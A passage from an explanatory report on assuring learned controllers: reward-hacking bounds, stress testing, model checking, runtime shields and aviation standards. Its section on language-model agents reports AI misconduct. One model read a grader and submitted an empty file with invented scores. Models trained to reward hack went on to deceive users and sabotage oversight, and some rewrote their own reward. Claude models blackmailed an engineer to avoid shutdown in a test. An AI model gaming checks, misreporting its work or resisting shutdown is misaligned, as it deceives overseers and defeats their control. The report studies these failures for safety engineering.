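where μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.8, or about 0.18. If χ² is 1, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

χ² grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If cars wait on the slip road 0.1 per cent of the time under the base policy and 20 per cent under the new one, χ² is about 40. The proxy reward would then have to rise by 3.8 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

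During training, the method subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return, using a second neural network to estimate the difference between the policies. Language model training commonly penalises differences in individual actions instead. This is less effective for controllers because small differences can accumulate, a problem that per-decision error rates share. For example, slightly lower insulin doses at every step can take a patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

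Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, although in their glucose task the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. These are the median true returns, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
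| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, close to the base policy's actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, close to the states and actions it visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Staying close to the visited states and actions prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. It achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task.

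The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they knew the true reward. Engineers who don't know it would have to estimate r or choose a cautious setting. They also need a base policy that is safe enough, since outperforming it does not show that the new policy meets a requirement. Correlation mostly reflects common events, so r can still be close to 1 when the proxy omits crashes that occur once in a million trips.

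Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flagged a policy when its actions differed too much from a trusted policy's. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Language-model agents

Language models that use tools also take sequences of actions and often learn from rewards, so similar gaps appear in their training and testing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, found that the script never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

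The models took shortcuts in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate. It was trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the shortcuts, though the two models also differ in other parts of their later training. Making the test environment harder to exploit, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate by 88 per cent without reducing success at the tasks. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so even a model with no recorded shortcuts could have a true rate of up to about 4 per cent.

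Reward hacking in one task may also affect behaviour in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to reward hack made both more likely to deceive users about their tool use and to sabotage oversight in separate tests. Thaman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments also showed sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations, and some countermeasures reduced this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two older studies and rates their evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one study, models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks later rewrote their own reward, but in less than 1 per cent of cases.

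Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure to generalise. Anthropic had trained its Claude models for safety mostly in conversations, and some of them behaved badly in a test that gave them tools and a fictional dilemma, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations, so the test result made the models look safer than they were.

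A set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own dilemmas improved the test score as much as a dilemma set 28 times its size and did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

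## Checking the trained policy against the requirement

Engineers have to check a trained policy by counting the events that the requirement limits, such as struck pedestrians per million crossings, because a policy can earn a high return and still break the requirement. With a crash penalty of 100, the delivery robot's short route returns 8 points on average and its long route 7.9, so choosing by return would favour the short route, which has 20 times the crash risk and breaks the 1 per cent limit. A policy can also earn a high return by exploiting a gap in the reward.

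People who did not design the reward should plan these tests. A designer who forgot the standing bus passengers when writing the reward will probably forget them in the test plan too. AMLAS-RL gives this job to a separate verification team.

The same simulator can still mislead both teams. In its safety objectives for autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022), the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another. A policy that exploits a fault in the first would then probably do badly in the second. The club warns that a second simulator is likely to be expensive and that the two sets of results may be difficult to compare.

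### Random trials and rare events

The simplest test is to run the policy many times in a simulator that randomly varies the weather, pedestrians and traffic, and count the violations. The tester must specify a probability distribution for everything that varies and a rule for recognising a violation. The test gives a failure rate with a margin of error, and it works for any policy because it doesn't require understanding how the policy makes decisions.

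Rare failures make this test expensive. By the rule of three, showing that the robot's controller meets its limit of 0.4 struck pedestrians per million crossings takes 7.5 million crossings without a strike. Measuring the rate takes even longer. If p is the probability of a strike and n the number of crossings, the standard error is roughly this fraction of the rate:

1 / √(np)

To get it down to 10 per cent, engineers need about 100 strikes, which at 0.4 per million takes 250 million crossings.

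Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose every strike begins with a pedestrian stepping out suddenly. This happens on one crossing in 10,000, and the robot hits the pedestrian 0.4 per cent of the time, which gives 0.4 strikes per million crossings. The engineers now make a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated crossings. Since this is 5,000 times too often, each strike counts as only 1/5,000 of a strike:

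estimated rate = (strikes / crossings) × 1/5,000

Strikes now occur on 0.2 per cent of simulated crossings, so observing 100 of them takes about 50,000 crossings instead of 250 million. Showing that the robot meets its limit takes only 750 step-outs without a strike, or about 1,500 crossings.

This works only if the engineers know how strikes begin. Suppose the robot also reverses into someone once per million crossings, which by itself breaks the limit. The 50,000 simulated crossings have about a 5 per cent chance of including such an accident. The engineers would probably report a rate of 0.4 per million with a small margin of error, although the true rate is 1.4.

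### Errors in the simulator

Extra runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct errors in the simulator. A robot that hits 0.4 people per million simulated crossings would hit 1.2 per million real crossings if real pedestrians step out three times as often as simulated ones.

The measured performance of an aircraft collision avoidance system depends heavily on the choice of simulated encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X and with its predecessor, TCAS, on three sets of encounters. ACAS X reduced the probability by 17, 20 and 54 per cent on the three sets. The probability with ACAS X ranged from 0.017 to 1.9 per cent, a factor of more than 100. Even the smallest set had 100,000 encounters, so chance explains little of this variation. An engineer who wants a rate for real flights has to know which set most resembles them.

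### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. It uses reinforcement learning to control everything in the simulator that would normally be random, such as gusts of wind or the movements of a pedestrian. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances x that ends in a failure:

maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the final state is a failure

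The search receives these rewards:

- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most probable one has the highest return.

This reward can itself rank a near miss above a failure. Suppose the logarithms add up to −40 for a failure and −10 for a near miss with d = 5. The near miss scores −15 and the failure scores R_E − 40, so the failure ranks higher only if R_E is above 25. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this with a very large penalty for every run that ends without a failure.

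*Adaptive Stress Testing* applies its method to a prototype of ACAS X. The search had no access to the program's internal state, so it controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The search chose the pilots' movements to cause near collisions, so these figures are not collision rates.

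The main benefit is that engineers can replay each failure and look for its cause. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In other encounters, three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and all kept to the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

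The team also searched for encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting situations for each system, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Developers could use the same method to compare a retrained policy with its previous version.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a policy is safe. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on a failure that isn't the most likely one. They add that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. That limit applies to each sequence of events separately, and the total risk can be higher. A million different sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a risk of one in a thousand.

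### Calculating an upper limit on the risk

Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk from a mathematical model of the policy and its environment. Let Pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise,

Pₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) Pₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the policy's next action leads to s′.

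A robot's position can take infinitely many values, so the calculation cannot treat each state separately. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group similar states into regions. For each region, they calculate the highest and lowest probability that the neural network will choose each action, then assume the most dangerous combination of these probabilities. This gives a certain upper limit on the risk, which random trials cannot give.

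They tested the method on three small tasks. The limit depended heavily on the settings, such as the shape of the regions:

| Task | Steps | Lowest limit on the risk | Highest limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | 0% | 63% |
| Following a car without hitting it | 7 | 3.1% | 62% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 5.7% |

For the ball, the analysis using octagonal regions proved that the policy never fails within 20 steps, while the analysis using rectangular regions gave an upper limit on the probability of failure of up to 63 per cent. A high limit may therefore mean only that the regions are too coarse.

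Bacci and Parker's networks had just two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and these runs were typically the longest they could check in three hours. The delivery robot takes 1,000 steps to cross a street. Bacci and Parker's model also assumes that the policy observes the true state and that each action has a known result, so it leaves out sensor errors and unpredictable pedestrians. Imrie and colleagues could check whole missions because they used a simplified model, but the reliability of their results depends on how accurate that model is.

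### Testing again after retraining

Retraining adjusts weights throughout a network, so a robot that learns to wait longer at one junction may behave differently at another. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose that any change to a policy in the most critical class should require a new certification. In the next most critical class, developers could train a policy for new situations without a full recertification if they show that its existing behaviour has not changed.

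SCSC also warns that evidence from earlier versions weakens with each new one, and suggests a minimum set of tests to repeat every time. These tests can reveal that an update has broken something, but developers may gradually fit the policy to them.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad policy will pass. Suppose a policy just over the risk limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the final test. If the engineers train and test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, they would need about twice as many crossings in each test.

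### Runtime shields

A runtime shield checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that would break a rule. Suppose the policy's next action is to cross the road when a bus is 30 metres away. The shield is programmed with an assumed top bus speed of 10 metres per second, so the bus could arrive in 3 seconds. The robot needs 4 seconds to cross, so the shield makes it wait.

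If the shield's model covers everything that can happen, and the robot always has a safe action available, even a badly trained policy cannot break the rule. Limits on expected cost don't guarantee this for individual missions. The shield also keeps working after retraining. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) contrasts this with checking a finished policy in every possible state, which engineers have to repeat after each update.

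The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the bus is 50 metres away, the model predicts that it will take at least 5 seconds to arrive, so the shield allows the crossing. But a bus travelling at 15 metres per second arrives in 3.3 seconds, while the robot is still in the road. The shield also depends on accurate perception. In Tallinn, a shield that relied on the misread traffic signal would have let the robot cross.

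Krasowski explains that other road users' movements are hard to model, and that a poorly specified rule may allow a car at a city junction only to stand still. Some shields instead block only actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

With a shield, the designers no longer have to choose a penalty for driving in front of a bus. The shield enforces that rule, so the reward can cover only delivery time and comfort. In Krasowski's experiments, policies with this kind of protection typically learned at least as fast as policies that had to learn safety from the reward. But a policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the danger on its own, so engineers should test and deploy the two together. A shield also cannot ensure that the robot delivers its parcels, so the reward still has to include that requirement.

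### From component guarantees to system guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method. The first step analyses and tests the whole system, largely in simulation, to find hazards that arise when its parts interact. The second examines the learned component separately and aims for a statistical guarantee:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

For example, engineers might be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent.

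Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network can achieve this alone, so they add a runtime monitor. The monitor groups past inputs by similarity and records whether the network handled each group correctly. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the network's output if the input resembles past successes and rejects the output if it resembles past failures. They describe how to limit the error within each group and how to estimate the chance that a future input belongs to a known group, but leave combining the two into one guarantee for future work.

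A complete set of component guarantees may not provide a guarantee for the system, a question Bensalem and colleagues raise themselves. If the system fails only when a component does, three components that each have an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, give a system failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent, with at least 85 per cent confidence. But a system can also fail when every component meets its specification. SMIRK, for example, hit a running pedestrian although its detector had met its requirements.

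A guarantee for a perception component may also no longer hold when a new controller changes the component's inputs. The second step has a more basic problem when applied to the controller itself, because there is often no single right action to count errors against. Most of the evidence for a learned controller therefore has to come from the first step.

### Standards and regulation

Aviation authorities have started with systems that learn from data, which are easier to assess. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the 2023 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. EASA's regulatory proposal of November 2025 includes unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned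 Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, excludes the most safety-critical functions, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suits a detector much better than a controller.

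The committee originally planned to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 addresses the safety evaluation of autonomous products. SCSC, which compares its own objectives with the main headings of UL 4600, says a reward should encourage the desired behaviour "without, for example, leaving any loopholes for reward hacking". It also distinguishes between a simulator that gives the wrong reward and a reward that describes the wrong behaviour, two faults that need different fixes.

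Its advice on test coverage is less useful for robots. It suggests counting the combinations of state and action that the tests cover. This works for a small grid, but a robot with continuous measurements almost never returns to exactly the same state. The count also ignores the order of actions, which often determines whether a robot crashes.

Ribeiro and colleagues have proposed more detailed rules for aviation, covering the algorithm, the simulated environment, the aircraft or other agent, its actions, the hazards and later updates. In the two most critical classes, a neural network policy could act only in combinations of state and action that developers have already tested, so someone would have to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same. The reward is not one of the six areas, but assessors should still examine it, because they should first test any hazards that it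 omits or penalizes too lightly.
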